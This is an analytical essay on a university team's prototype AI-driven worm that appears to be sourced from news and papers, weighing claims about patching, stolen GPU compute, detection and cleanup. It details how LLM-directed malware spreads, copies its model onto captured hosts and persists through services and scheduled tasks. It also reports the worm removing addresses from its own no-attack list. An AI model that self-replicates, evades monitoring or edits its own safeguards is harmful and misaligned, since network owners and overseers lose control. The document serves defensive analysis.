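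Agee added that the worm was noisy. It scanned the network, repeated failed attacks and kept trying to raise its access rights, and he thought even basic monitoring could catch some of this. The team's figures support his point. Across the 15 runs, 608 attempts, or about 40 per run, failed to gain control of the host. Not every failure would set off an alarm, but a defender would have had many chances to notice the worm during the week.

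Hutchins, who teaches AI strategy at Lipscomb University, called the claim that the worm could target almost any device "technically correct and emotionally misleading". He argued that any connected device with vulnerable software is open to attack in theory, and that this has been true of malicious software for decades. He is right that "could target" doesn't indicate how often an attack would succeed, and the university put a version of the claim in its headline.

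His objection does not undermine the team's main point, though. Cameras and Windows servers have both been open to attack for years, but someone had to write a separate attack for each. The Toronto worm could work out both attacks itself. Hutchins accepted this in the same interview, where he said the advance was in how quickly an attacker can choose attacks on known weaknesses and put them in order.

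Jamieson O'Reilly's business is testing clients' security by attacking it, so he is better placed than either of them to judge how a real company would fare. He told Goldman that he had "no doubt" AI-driven spread was a real and growing capability, and called the research "an important warning sign rather than a surprise". But he had reservations about how the worm would fare against a working company's controls.

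O'Reilly had taken the same position a month earlier on a different study, in which Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested whether AI models could copy themselves. According to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, he compared many such test environments to "soft jelly" but insisted that the research was still valuable. His caution is somewhat more credible because fear of AI attacks would be good for his business. The same is true of Dan Lahav, who expected a wide gap between the laboratory and real damage even though his company specialises in threats from AI.

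Trevor Horwitz, head of information security at the security company TrustNet, rejected the idea of a new class. In TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt*, he described AI worms as an evolution of problems that security chiefs already understand, such as automated malware and weak segmentation. He also argued that real networks are harder to spread through than a laboratory network because they are "messy", full of old systems, inconsistent settings and security tools.

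Messiness may not help defenders as much as Horwitz suggests. Security tools would hinder the worm, but the planted weaknesses came from old systems and inconsistent settings, and the team designed the worm to cope with variety. Mike Wilkes, who holds the same post at Aikido Security, told TechTarget that known flaws, weak passwords and bad settings should worry large companies because they have so many old systems, exceptions and unmanaged devices. But he saw no need to panic, and recommended the "boring controls" that companies already know about. Although he works for a security vendor, he warned companies against buying products advertised as protection from AI malware.

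Horwitz also predicted that, in the near term, attackers were more likely to use AI for parts of an attack, such as writing deceptive emails or choosing which flaw to exploit, than to release a worm that does everything alone. This prediction could matter more than the argument over novelty. If he is right, the Toronto result could accurately show what models can do and still be a poor guide to what criminals will do with them first.

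### What both sides accept

Everyone quoted here accepts that the prototype worked in the laboratory and that it relied on known kinds of weakness. Hutchins found the reliance on known weaknesses reassuring because companies can defend themselves with familiar measures, while Wilkes and the Toronto team found it worrying because so many companies have not taken those measures.

Papernot and Hutchins even agree on what to do first. Papernot advised the public to install updates, use strong passwords and turn on multifactor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password. Hutchins recommended the same three things. No one claims that this worm was hard to spot, either. Its builders list the traces it left, and the research firm Forrester, in *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical*, judged that it would probably have been easy to detect, though a more sophisticated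 version would be harder.

Both sides also expect better models to make such worms more capable. The team expects fewer of the coding errors that caused most of its worm's failed attacks. Lahav, despite his doubts about real damage, told the New York Times that AI would keep improving and that companies should fix as many flaws as they can.

Cheek, a cybercrime researcher at the security company Flare, based most of his argument on this expectation. He listed much the same limits as the sceptics, including slow spread and frequent failure, but treated them as a "baseline" that would rise as the models improved. He argued that companies should stop assuming they are too uninteresting to attack, because a worm will choose targets only by whether it can reach them. Cheek mentioned that some researchers and practitioners expect practical autonomous attacks within 12 to 18 months, but he did not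 name them or give their reasons. He also recommended monitoring what a company exposes to the internet, a service that Flare sells.

How fast the models will improve is less settled, and the same dispute arose again in October over Anthropic's study of self-copying AI. Zhou and Freeman found that small models could complete many of the steps but not the whole process. A larger open-weight model, GLM-5.2, could complete it, and reached all eight machines on a simulated network in four of five trials. Zhou and Freeman projected from past progress that small models would match it by the end of 2026. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, replied that the experiment "was engineered to succeed", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. He pointed out that the researchers had told the programs to spread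 and had let anyone access the target machines without a login.

Only part of Kurtzer's criticism would apply to Toronto. The team there also told its worm to spread and chose weak targets, but the worm had to break into them and often failed.

### Where they part

Agee and the Toronto team describe the limits of the experiment in almost the same terms. They disagree about how much work remains between a worm that succeeds on an undefended network and one that does serious harm. The team thinks the hard part is over, while the sceptics think much of it is still to come. That disagreement comes down to four more specific questions:

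- Would patching stop such a worm? Tom Vazdar says it would simply find another hole. Hutchins still counts prompt patching among the defences that work, and Ari Herbert-Voss, who runs the AI security company RunSybil, wants companies to patch much faster.
- Can the worm really run on stolen computing power at no cost to the attacker? The team says each new infection is free. O'Reilly expects the large model files to give the worm away as it moves them around a network.
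- Would it get through a network with active defences and segmentation? The team did not test this, and most of the sceptics' case depends on the answer.
- Is it new? The team claims a break with all earlier worms, whereas Horwitz sees familiar problems getting worse. Other researchers had also built self-copying AI programs before June 2026.

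## Would patching stop it?

Tom Vazdar, who teaches at the Open Institute of Technology and did not work on the Toronto worm, said "You can't patch your way out of it". He reasoned that the worm "doesn't rely on a single vulnerability class", so if someone closes one hole, it will find another. Live Science used the first quote as the headline of its June article, but the headline didn't name him, so readers could easily take the words for the researchers' own.

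Guan and colleagues wrote more narrowly on the lab's website that patching the specific flaw a conventional worm uses will stop that worm but not theirs, and that there is "no single defence" against theirs. Neither remark means that patching is useless, and in their paper they urge companies to patch faster. Papernot went further in the New York Times article that The Star also ran, saying that only "a perfectly secure system" would be enough.

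These statements mix up three claims that each need different evidence: that one patch will not stop the worm, that patching cannot keep up with newly published flaws, and that patching cannot stop the worm at all.

### One patch

A patch for the flaw that WannaCry used would have protected one of the 33 hosts in FakeCorp. The worm took over that host in eight of the 15 runs, so the patch would have prevented about half a takeover per run, out of an average of 23. No other single patch would have prevented much more than one takeover per run, because no two hosts had the same published flaw.

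This fits the team's claim, but the network's design guaranteed it. A real company may have hundreds of laptops with identical software, and one patch can fix the same weakness on all of them. The worm could still look for other weaknesses on those laptops, but it would have lost its easiest way to spread.

Vazdar's prediction that the worm will find another hole could mean that it will move on to other machines or that it will find a new way into a patched one. The worm did move on to other machines in the test runs, but the team never deliberately tested whether it could find a new way into a machine after someone had closed the planted hole. The closest evidence comes from the host that the team set up incorrectly in ten runs. According to Guan and colleagues, the worm could not exploit it in those runs. This evidence is weak because it concerns only one host, and the mistake may have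 kept the vulnerable program from running.

Guan and colleagues also oversimplify the contrast with earlier worms when they write that patching a worm's fixed set of flaws has so far been enough to interrupt its spread. In 2017, NotPetya was already using stolen passwords to enter machines that had the relevant patch. The Toronto worm had a much wider choice of other ways to spread.

### Keeping up with new flaws

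Three flaws in FakeCorp were newer than the model's training. One was in Marimo, a program for writing and running code in a web browser. The other two, nicknamed Copy Fail and Dirty Frag, let an ordinary user of a Linux machine become its administrator.

| Flaw | Became public in 2026 | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Marimo | 8 April | 27 | 13 | 48% |
| Copy Fail | 29 April | 23 | 13 | 57% |
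| Dirty Frag | May | 17 | 15 | 88% |
| All three | | 67 | 41 | 61% |

On the twelve hosts with older published flaws, the worm succeeded in only 118 of 392 attempts, or 30%. It probably did better on the new flaws because they were easier to exploit. Dirty Frag, for example, works almost every time for an attacker who follows the published method. Three hosts are too few for a general comparison, but the results show that the model could exploit a flaw that wasn't in its training data.

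The worm could exploit the new flaws because the team had given it instructions. FakeCorp had no internet connection, and the worm looked up the flaws in a local store of documents. For each of the two Linux flaws, one document containing published instructions was enough. Goldman wrote that the worm could read new security notices "online in real time", but the team did not test that. A worm on the open internet would have to find the right notice itself and tell good instructions from bad ones.

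Guan and colleagues say that the worm can take up new flaws "within hours of disclosure". This is a projection, because the team did not measure how quickly new information could reach a spreading worm. The attacker would have to send updates to the copies, which would give defenders a connection to look for, or the copies would have to fetch the information themselves. The University of Toronto and TechTarget both suggest that a worm with internet access could do this before companies had patched. That is plausible, since notices of new flaws are public and many infected machines would be online.

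Whether a patch would arrive in time depends on the flaw. Going by the dates in the team's references, Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, announced fixes for Copy Fail one day after it became public, while attackers were using the Marimo flaw within ten hours. Working attack code for Dirty Frag came out before most versions of Linux had a patch. In the last two cases, attackers could act before patches were installed, even without a self-copying AI.

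The prototype spread slowly, gaining roughly three hosts a day over the first five days on a network where every host was meant to be vulnerable. A company that patched a new flaw within two or three days would probably have lost few machines to this worm through that flaw. The danger would be greater if a worm had already infected many networks, since all its copies could start using a new flaw at about the same time. The team also expects the worm to get faster as models and GPUs improve.

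### More flaws than anyone can fix

Ari Herbert-Voss told Goldman that organisations which "patch on human timelines" will increasingly fall behind. He added that most already have more vulnerabilities than they can realistically fix, so they need to know which ones would let an attacker take control. According to Goldman, company security teams had just learned from Claude Mythos how many unpatched flaws their systems contained.

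Gary McGraw, who thinks the main problem is money, had simpler advice: "Fix your damn software." Both can be right, but a company that spent more on patching without choosing carefully which flaws to fix could waste much of the extra effort on flaws that no attacker would use.

An adaptive worm could make that choice harder. Attackers may ignore many flaws because exploiting them would take too much work for too little gain, but a worm that does the work itself might make some of them worthwhile. The Toronto results don't show how well the worm would do against flaws that attackers have ignored, because the team took most of its published flaws from the US government's list of those already exploited.

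A worm that depends on published instructions cannot use a flaw whose details are still secret. Maintainers of open-source software rely on this when they keep a flaw quiet until a patch is ready. But *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the developer Anil Madhavapeddy, whose AI agents found a way to exploit a flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about". He could have used it well before the public patch came out. The programmer Simon Willison commented that open-source projects will need new ways of handling such flaws. The Toronto worm did nothing comparable, and its small model had trouble even with published flaws. But an attacker could use a stronger model to write instructions for exploiting an unpublished flaw, then give them to a worm.

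Defenders can use AI as well. Dan Lahav suggested that companies use it to patch more flaws, and Guan and colleagues recommend using it to find weaknesses before an attacker does. AI is less reliable at writing the fixes. In *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, Bressers (2026) interviewed the co-author of a study which found that half of AI-generated patches fail. A bad patch can leave a machine vulnerable while its owner believes it is safe, so somebody has to test each one, which takes up some of the time that AI saved. The Toronto team lists automatic checking of patches among defenders' most important needs.

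Even a good patch protects nobody until someone installs it, as WannaCry's victims found.

### If every patch were in place

The Toronto worm used no zero-days, so a company could in principle patch every published flaw of the kind it exploited, except during the short periods before a patch existed. How much difference would that have made in FakeCorp?

According to the team's description of the network, the planned attacks on 15 of the 33 hosts each involved at least one published flaw. The other 18 hosts had only misconfigurations or mistakes in custom software. Those 18 account for 178 of the worm's 337 takeovers, or 53%, in the team's per-host results.

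With every patch installed and the same success rate on the remaining hosts, the worm would still have taken over about 12 machines per run, roughly half its actual total. This estimate is rough because the worm would have had fewer copies to attack from, but each copy would also have had fewer targets to divide its time between. Patching would not have removed the main source of stolen passwords, since the team had put the passwords that linked several hosts on machines without published flaws.

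Patches might also have protected fewer than 15 hosts. On five of them, the worm needed the published flaw only to turn an ordinary user's access into administrator control. It got that access through a reused password, a login the team supplied, or a weakness in a web page. Patching would have denied it administrator control of those five, but a worm can often copy itself with only ordinary access.

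The 18 hosts without published flaws needed several kinds of repair. Some had default or reused passwords, which their owner could change. Others ran services that anyone could use without logging in, or let ordinary users edit files that the machine later ran with administrator rights. Changing the settings would fix both problems. Several had faults in web pages that the team had written for the test. A company with similar faults in its own pages would need a programmer to correct them, because software makers don't issue updates for another company's code. A camera had an access key built into its software, which in a real product only the maker could remove.

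The claim that patching cannot stop the worm at all therefore depends on what counts as patching. If it means installing updates, FakeCorp supports the claim, although the team chose the mix of weaknesses, so 18 in 33 is not an estimate for real companies. If it also means correcting settings, passwords and home-made code, the runs contain no evidence that the worm could have kept spreading. Even Bob Hutchins, whom Live Science quoted as disagreeing with Vazdar, did not rely on updates alone.

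The order of repairs matters once a worm is inside a network. Guan and colleagues warn that surviving copies can reinfect a cleaned machine. Deleting the worm from a machine achieves little if the weakness is still there, and a patch does not invalidate a password that other copies already have.

### How many weak machines are too many?

A worm can die out on a network that still has vulnerable machines. In 2005, Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi's *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* gave an exact condition under which a worm that chooses internet addresses at random is certain to die out. The number of addresses each infected host tries, multiplied by the share of addresses with a vulnerable machine, must be one or less. Each infected host then infects at most one other on average.

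Their example was Code Red, a worm from 2001. It had about 360,000 vulnerable machines to find among 4.3 billion possible addresses, so an infected machine had to try about 11,930 addresses on average to infect another. If owners had patched half of the vulnerable machines, an infected machine would have needed twice as many tries.

Sellke and colleagues assumed that a worm always succeeds when it finds a vulnerable host. The Toronto worm often failed, so a version of the calculation that fits it needs a third number:

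**New infections per infected host = hosts reached × share vulnerable × chance of success**

Suppose each infected host reaches 20 others and eventually infects 60% of the vulnerable ones. If all 20 were vulnerable, it would infect 12, so the worm dies out if fewer than one host in 12, or about 8%, is vulnerable. If each infected host reaches only five others, for example because the network is segmented, it would infect at most three on average, and the threshold rises to one in three, or about 33%.

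The 60% is an illustration, but it is close to the 62% of hosts on which the Toronto worm had started a working copy after a week. A less capable worm would need more weak machines, and a better one would need fewer:

| Hosts reached by each infected host | Threshold at 30% success | Threshold at 60% success | Threshold at 90% success |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 67% | 33% | 22% |
| 20 | 17% | 8% | 6% |

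These figures assume that every infected host infects the same number of others, that vulnerable hosts are scattered at random, and that copies do not attack hosts another copy has already infected. They also assume a fixed chance of success, although the Toronto worm's copies could improve each other's chances by sharing passwords. The figures treat a host as vulnerable if it has any weakness the worm can use, and treat every other host as immune.

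Below the threshold, an outbreak still infects some machines before it dies out. If each infected host reaches 20 others, 5% of machines are vulnerable, and 60% of attacks on vulnerable machines succeed, each infected host infects 0.6 others on average. An outbreak that starts on one machine then infects an average of 2.5 machines, including the first. If 20% of machines are vulnerable, each infected host infects 2.4 others on average, and the worm can spread until it begins to run out of targets.

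A single patch can bring the vulnerable share close to zero for a worm like WannaCry, which exploits one particular flaw, but for an adaptive worm that share includes every machine with any weakness the worm can exploit. In a company where 10% of machines lack a patch and a different 10% have a misconfiguration, installing every patch cuts the vulnerable share from 20% to 10%. If each infected host reaches 20 machines and succeeds against 60% of the vulnerable ones, it still infects an average of 1.2 others. To stop the spread, the company would also have to correct some of the misconfigurations or reduce the number of machines each host can reach.

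A copy of the Toronto prototype would have taken a long time to reach 20 hosts. Going by the team's table of results for each host, roughly 21 copies, including the original, made about 66 attempts in each week-long run. That is about three attempts per copy, and at that pace 20 attempts would take more than six weeks. Many copies started late, so one that ran for the full week could have made more than three. The number of hosts a copy reaches therefore depends partly on how long it runs before someone notices and removes it.

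*Thresholds for virus spread on networks*, a 2006 mathematical paper on such outbreaks, uses the same threshold of one new infection per infected machine. Its model leaves out patching of healthy machines during an outbreak, on the assumption that worms spread much faster than people patch. That was reasonable for worms at the time, but a worm that needs five days to reach half of a small network gives its victims a chance to reduce the share of vulnerable machines while it is still spreading.

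The assumption most likely to fail in a real company is that weak machines are scattered at random. An office where every computer has the same administrator password could lose all of them, even if only 5% of the company's machines were vulnerable. Stopping an outbreak doesn't require Papernot's "perfectly secure system", but a low average rate of vulnerability across the company wouldn't protect an office like that.

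## Can it run on stolen computing power at no cost?

Each attack by the Toronto worm takes hundreds of queries to a language model, which has to run on a GPU. Guan and colleagues expect that GPU to belong to a victim, so that "the attacker's marginal cost per new infection is zero".

Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit of something. Copying a program costs almost nothing, even if writing it took months of paid work. A worm's marginal cost is what the attacker spends to infect one more machine, excluding anything spent before its release.

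### What "cheap" leaves out

An attacker would first have to build the harness and buy, rent or steal a GPU to run the model until the worm captured one. The Toronto team assumed that the worm had already captured some GPUs on other networks. The team quotes prices of about $25,000 to $40,000 for a recent data-centre GPU, but renting one for a few weeks would cost far less.

Live Science called the worm "cheap" in its June headline, and Gizmodo wrote that it could take over a network "at almost no cost". Guan and colleagues call it a "low-cost design" on the lab's website. Neither their paper nor the website gives a total cost for building or running the worm. The claim that the worm is cheap therefore rests on the free model and the argument about marginal cost.

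The team reports using 30 GPUs for 15 simultaneous week-long runs, or two GPUs per run. That gives each run 336 GPU-hours. The average run produced 20.4 working copies, so each new copy took at most roughly 16 GPU-hours, including failed attacks. At an illustrative rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, each new copy would cost about $33.

That is much less than a skilled intruder would charge to break into one machine by hand. The team's argument that small firms become worth attacking would therefore still hold even if the attacker paid for every query. Most of the saving comes from replacing the expert, and stealing the GPU saves little more on a small scale.

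Theft matters more in a large attack. Infecting 300,000 machines, as WannaCry did, would take about five million GPU-hours at the same rate, or $10 million at the same rental price. Doing it in a week would take nearly 30,000 GPUs. A company renting out that many would probably notice what they were being used for and could switch them off, so using stolen GPUs would also protect the attacker from a shutdown by the rental company.

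### Whose GPUs ran the worm?

In the 15 main runs, the worm stole none of the computing power that ran its model. Each test network had five hosts that stood in for GPU machines, so equipping all 15 networks with real GPUs would have required 75, and the laboratory had only 30. The team put those 30 in a shared pool outside the test networks, where they could process about 150 queries at once, or ten per run. When the worm captured a stand-in, it launched more copies of itself to imitate the effect of gaining a GPU, but the pool did not grow.

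Only the first attacking machine contacted the pool. Every other copy sent its queries to the copy that had created it, which passed them up the chain to the first machine, and the answers came back the same way. A query from a fifth-generation copy went through four other captured hosts before it reached the first machine.

Guan and colleagues argue that the pool did not inflate the worm's success rates. If the worm fails to install its model on a new machine, it can still start an ordinary copy there and keep using a GPU it already has. But they admit that the pool may have made the worm look faster than it would be for an attacker with a single GPU, where queries could pile up.

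One of the laboratory's older GPUs could process about three queries at once, whereas each run averaged ten at once. With one such GPU, the first few copies of the worm would lose little time, but later ones would have to wait. The worm would then have made fewer attempts in the seven-day test and would probably have controlled fewer than 23 hosts at the end, even if each attempt had been just as likely to succeed.

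The pool could also have limited the worm, because it stayed the same size, whereas a worm that captured real GPUs would gain computing power as it spread. Which effect is larger depends on how soon the worm finds its first few GPUs.

### Installing the model on a captured machine

The team tested separately whether the worm could set up its model on a captured machine. They attached real GPUs to the five hosts and gave the worm the administrator passwords, so it did not have to break in. The worm then had to copy itself to a host, get the model running on that host's GPU, and start a new copy of itself that used that model.

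The worm replicated and ran its own local model in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). It replicated in another eight, for a total of 30 (93.8%), but those eight copies still depended on a GPU somewhere else. The team attributes the gap to the extra software that a local model needs, and expects that packaging it in advance would close much of the gap. That seems likely, since setting up a model server is routine work that people can script.

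Thirty-two attempts on five machines give only a rough figure, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 50% to 80%. Supplying the passwords was a reasonable way to isolate the installation step, because a worm that has taken over a host already has administrator access. But it meant the team never ran the whole sequence, in which the worm breaks into a GPU machine, installs its model there and uses that model to attack the next host.

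The separate results suggest the sequence could have worked on this network. In the main runs, the worm took control of about four of the five stand-in GPU hosts on average. With a 69% chance of installing the model on each, it would have had nearly three captured GPUs by the end of the week, slightly more than the two that each run had from the pool. It would still have needed an outside GPU until it captured its first.

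A complete test would have taken about six GPUs for a week, five for the hosts and one to start the worm. The team says it used the pool because its hardware was limited. That explains why it could not run 15 complete tests at once, but not why it didn't run even one. Safety may have been part of the reason, since the team notes that attaching a real GPU to a virtual machine weakens the barrier that keeps the worm inside, although it accepted that risk for the installation test.

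Guan and colleagues nevertheless write that the combination of "generated reasoning, self-replication, and self-sustaining compute" had not "been empirically demonstrated until now". Zhou and Freeman make a similar mistake. They cite the Toronto paper as showing that AI agents can scan a network, carry out an attack and copy a model to the target, but no single Toronto test included all three steps.

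Palisade Research came closer to a complete demonstration. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, Palisade's agents broke into a computer, copied their own model onto it and started a working copy, which then attacked further computers. This makes it more likely that the Toronto worm could have done the same, but doesn't prove it, because Palisade used different models and an easier set of targets.

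### Could removing one machine stop it?

The team says the worm has "no single point of failure", because the other copies are supposed to keep running if defenders shut down one GPU host.

The main runs could not test this because the first attacking machine was a single point of failure. Every query went through it, so disconnecting it would have cut off all the other copies from the model. The team doesn't report disconnecting a GPU host in any test to see whether the worm recovered.

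There is some evidence, from an accident, that the copies, at least, are hard to remove. The team excluded one run because it had mistakenly packaged administrator passwords with the worm. When the researchers tried to stop every copy in that run after 80 hours, they missed one, which still had the passwords and spread through the network again.

A company that cleaned all but one of its infected machines could be reinfected in the same way. But the surviving copy in this accident had passwords for the whole network, which made reinfection easy, and it could evidently still reach a working model. The accident therefore doesn't show what would happen if defenders found the GPUs.

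The worm needs at least one working GPU host, so Guan and colleagues go too far when they write that disabling "any subset of compromised hosts" would not neutralise it. It would be easy to stop if it had only one such host, but harder the more suitable GPUs it found, and very hard if it had hundreds in different countries.

### How many machines could run the model?

The team ran the model on GPUs with at least 80 gigabytes of memory. Graphics cards in home computers mostly have between 8 and 16. Gizmodo called phones and laptops built for AI "an abundant feeding ground" for this kind of worm. That is misleading about the prototype, because an ordinary laptop would have to send its queries to a much more powerful machine.

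Such machines are no longer rare. Guan and colleagues estimate that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs over four years, most with enough memory. They divided the company's data-centre revenue, which they put at $472 billion, by the price of a GPU.

The revenue figure appears to be $100 billion too high. Nvidia reported $15.0 billion, $47.5 billion, $115.2 billion and $193.7 billion for the four years, a total of about $371 billion. At the team's prices of $25,000 to $40,000 per GPU, that would buy roughly 9 to 15 million GPUs. Even this may be too many, because the revenue also includes networking equipment, but the team is still right that there are millions.

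A worm could reach far fewer of these GPUs. Many are in the data centres of large cloud and AI companies, which have specialist security staff, and a worm in a small accounting firm's network would have no direct route to them. Five of FakeCorp's 33 machines were stand-ins for GPU hosts, but few offices have that many GPUs of this class. The team acknowledges that the worm's spread on a real network would depend on how common GPU hosts are and how quickly the worm reached them.

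The worm would not need a GPU in every network, though. If a company allowed the outbound traffic, its infected machines could use a GPU captured somewhere else. In the main runs, two GPUs were enough to produce about 20 copies in a week, so a worm with one suitable GPU for every ten new copies could keep that pace. With fewer, it would spread more slowly but would not necessarily stop.

In 2023, a criminal campaign called Kinsing mined cryptocurrency on other people's machines by exploiting one of the same flaws that the team planted on a GPU host. This supports the idea of running on stolen hardware, though a mining program is much simpler to install than a language model.

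An attacker who could not find enough GPUs might instead use stolen accounts with AI companies or cloud providers, which the team expects a future worm could do. Such a worm would have access to better models, but it would lose some of the independence that makes the Toronto design worrying, because the provider could close the accounts.

### Moving the model

Jamieson O'Reilly, the security tester who doubted that the worm would do as well against a working company, also told Goldman that worms with local models would have to move large model files around a network, which creates unusual traffic that security teams could detect. WannaCry was a few megabytes, while a model that needs a GPU of this class takes up many gigabytes.

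His objection applies mainly to the GPU hosts, since only they need the model. In FakeCorp the worm would have had to install it on five machines at most. Zhou and Freeman point out that a worm could download its model from a public website instead of copying it from another victim. People who work with AI often download large models, so this might look normal on their machines. It should stand out on most others, and Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026) lists large model transfers among the things companies should watch for.

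O'Reilly also warned that defenders would lose this advantage as models improved and became smaller.

### Smaller models on cheaper machines

By October 2026, Anthropic had shown that a useful model could run without a powerful GPU. Zhou and Freeman split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes. Nolan reports that each box had four gigabytes of memory and cost about $55, so the set cost about $825. No single box could hold the model, but together they ran it slowly. Papernot told Vennavally-Rao that this was the new part of Anthropic's work, because it showed that an AI model does not need one powerful machine.

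In another test, a model with nine billion parameters worked out how to run a language model on eight of nine types of cheap hardware. The Toronto worm failed at the same kind of task in almost a third of its attempts, on much better machines. However, the models that Anthropic's agent installed were small and might not have been good enough to direct the attacks.

Cheap hardware also slows down a worm that is already slow. Red Code reports Anthropic's estimates that preparing devices to run a model takes 28 to 51 hours with the nine-billion-parameter model and 71 to 150 hours with Gemma. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double only every few days. A worm that also needed hundreds of answers from such a model for each break-in, as the Toronto worm did, could take even longer.

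These experiments weaken the argument that a shortage of large GPUs will keep such worms small. They don't yet show a worm running on household devices, because the small models could not complete the whole process and the target machines required no login. An attacker would still need a model that is small enough to run on cheap devices, good enough to break into them and fast enough to spread before their owners disconnect them.

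## Would it spread through a defended network?

Nobody tried to stop the Toronto worm during its 15 main runs. FakeCorp's machines kept ordinary logs, but no security software blocked the worm and nobody acted on them. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the runs therefore cannot show how the worm would fare on a mostly secure network where someone is looking for it.

The team argues that the threat outlasts the prototype's limits. This is reasonable for detection, since an attacker could add the means of hiding that the team left out. The argument is weaker for the other differences between FakeCorp and a well-run network, because even a more capable worm could not attack a machine it couldn't reach or exploit a weakness that wasn't there.

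### Weak machines among strong ones

Every host in FakeCorp had a planted weakness, so any host the worm chose was worth attacking. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) instead gave AI agents and ten paid professionals access to a large university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 hosts. The university patched its machines on a schedule, ran firewalls on them, and required intrusion detection on the more sensitive ones.

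The researchers' agent, ARTEMIS, found nine genuine vulnerabilities in ten hours and outscored nine of the ten professionals. This shows that AI agents can find weaknesses in a maintained network, but vulnerable machines were much rarer there than in FakeCorp. The ten professionals together found 49 different vulnerabilities. If each was on a different host, about 0.6% of the network was vulnerable. If a worm had a 60% chance of success against each vulnerable host, each copy would have to try about 270 hosts to start one new copy. In FakeCorp, each copy made about three attempts a week.

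This comparison is rough because the professionals had at most ten hours each and surely missed some weaknesses, one vulnerability can affect several machines, and a worm could rule out many hosts with a quick scan. But the Toronto worm wasted time on weaknesses that did not exist, and it would waste more on a network of mostly sound machines. ARTEMIS had the same problem. It reported logging in with default passwords when the server had only sent it back to the login page.

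Lin and colleagues also tried Incalmo, the Carnegie Mellon system that had reached its goal in 37 of 40 simulated networks. On the university network, it stalled while surveying the hosts and found nothing. They attribute this to its rigid sequence of tasks. The Toronto worm's model has more freedom within each stage, but the stages also follow a fixed sequence, so the worm's success in FakeCorp doesn't guarantee that it would work on 8,000 machines.

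However, the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. The agents also only had to report weaknesses, not use them to spread.

### Would anyone notice?

Many companies use software that learns how their machines normally behave and raises an alarm when one does something unusual, such as a printer logging in to a payroll server. This software is well suited to detecting a worm that devises its own attacks, because it does not rely on a list of known attacks. The Toronto worm behaved in several ways that such software could detect. Guan and colleagues report that its copies communicated over unusual network ports, added their own login keys to captured machines, and tried the same passwords on one host after another.

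The worm also made many attempts, about 64 in an average run. If each had a 5% chance of setting off an alarm that someone acted on, the chance of at least one such alarm during the week would be 96%. The first would come after 20 attempts on average, when the worm had taken about seven hosts. If the chance per attempt were only 1%, the worm would have slightly better than even odds of getting through the week unnoticed.

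That calculation treats every attempt as an independent chance of detection, but a system that misses one kind of behaviour may miss it every time. The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the UK government, saw this when it set AI agents to attack a copy of its own research platform. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, so a company with only that system could have had 64 chances to notice an attack like this and missed them all. A more advanced system detected some of the agent's activity, including repeated attempts to use credentials and unexpected network traffic.

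Guan and colleagues warn that a criminal's worm could delete logs and imitate normal traffic. Forrester adds that faster models will leave defenders less time to recognise unusual behaviour. But a worm that makes fewer break-in attempts to avoid detection will spread more slowly, and the prototype was already slow.

Security software on a captured machine may not help for long, because a worm with administrator control can switch it off. The Toronto team had a similar problem with one of its own safeguards, a list in the worm's code of addresses it was not allowed to attack. At various points the worm found the list and removed the address it was targeting. The team's main barriers held because they ran outside the virtual machines, where the worm could not change them. A company can do much the same by monitoring network traffic from separate equipment and copying its logs to a machine that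 ordinary hosts cannot alter.

Forrester also recommends decoys, which are fake machines or accounts. Employees have no reason to use them, so almost any activity on one is suspicious, however well the intruder imitates normal traffic. Decoy passwords might work particularly well against the Toronto worm, because its copies shared the passwords they found and tried them on other machines.

### Dividing the network

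Every machine in FakeCorp could contact every other, which Guan and colleagues call a worst case. On a segmented network, a captured printer might be able to contact only the print server, giving the worm one target instead of 32. To go further, the worm would have to take over one of the few machines that connect the segments, and defenders can watch those closely.

These connections can matter more than the number of infections inside each segment. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* illustrates this with an invented example in which malicious instructions spread between two groups of AI agents. Neither group could sustain an outbreak alone, but infections passing between them raised the overall rate to 1.092 new infections per existing one, just enough for an outbreak to grow. Isolating the agents from outside connections and making infections less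 persistent cut the rate to 0.381, so the outbreak would die out.

Guan and colleagues also recommend zero trust, an approach in which a system checks the user's identity and permissions at every request, including requests from inside the company. A worm on a receptionist's computer could then open only what the receptionist may open. Zero trust would do less against flaws that let an attacker in without logging in, and FakeCorp had several.

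Giving every machine a different password is simpler. The planned attacks on five FakeCorp hosts began with a password from another machine, and on three more hosts a reused password gave the worm administrator rights. Unique passwords would have blocked the planned attacks on those eight hosts, about a quarter of the network. The worm might have found another way into some of them. The team did not test this measure or any of the others.

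### Cleaning up

When a company finds an infected host, it usually cuts the host's network connection first, so that the host cannot attack other machines while staff repair it. The run that Guan and colleagues excluded from their results shows why stopping the worm's processes is a poor substitute for this.

In that run, the worm had FakeCorp's administrator passwords by mistake. The researchers stopped its copies by hand but missed one, which started a second wave. They missed it even though they had built both the network and the worm, and the worm was not hiding from them. A company's staff would know much less about what they were looking for, so they would do better to disconnect every suspect machine at once and change all the passwords the worm might have found before reconnecting anything. That would have removed the surviving copy's main advantage, although it might still have spread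 in the slower, ordinary way.

Ending the worm's process may not be enough to stop it, even on a single machine. In two runs, the worm arranged to survive a shutdown. In one, it registered a copy as a service that the host would restart automatically, and in the other, it created a scheduled task that kept launching a new copy. Reinstalling an infected machine from a clean backup is therefore safer than just ending the process.

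The accident shows what a worm could do if it found a single account or password store that opens most of a network's machines, and some real networks have one. But one accident cannot show how often a surviving copy would restart an outbreak, and this worm survived because the researchers overlooked it, not because it did anything clever.

### Tests with defences in place

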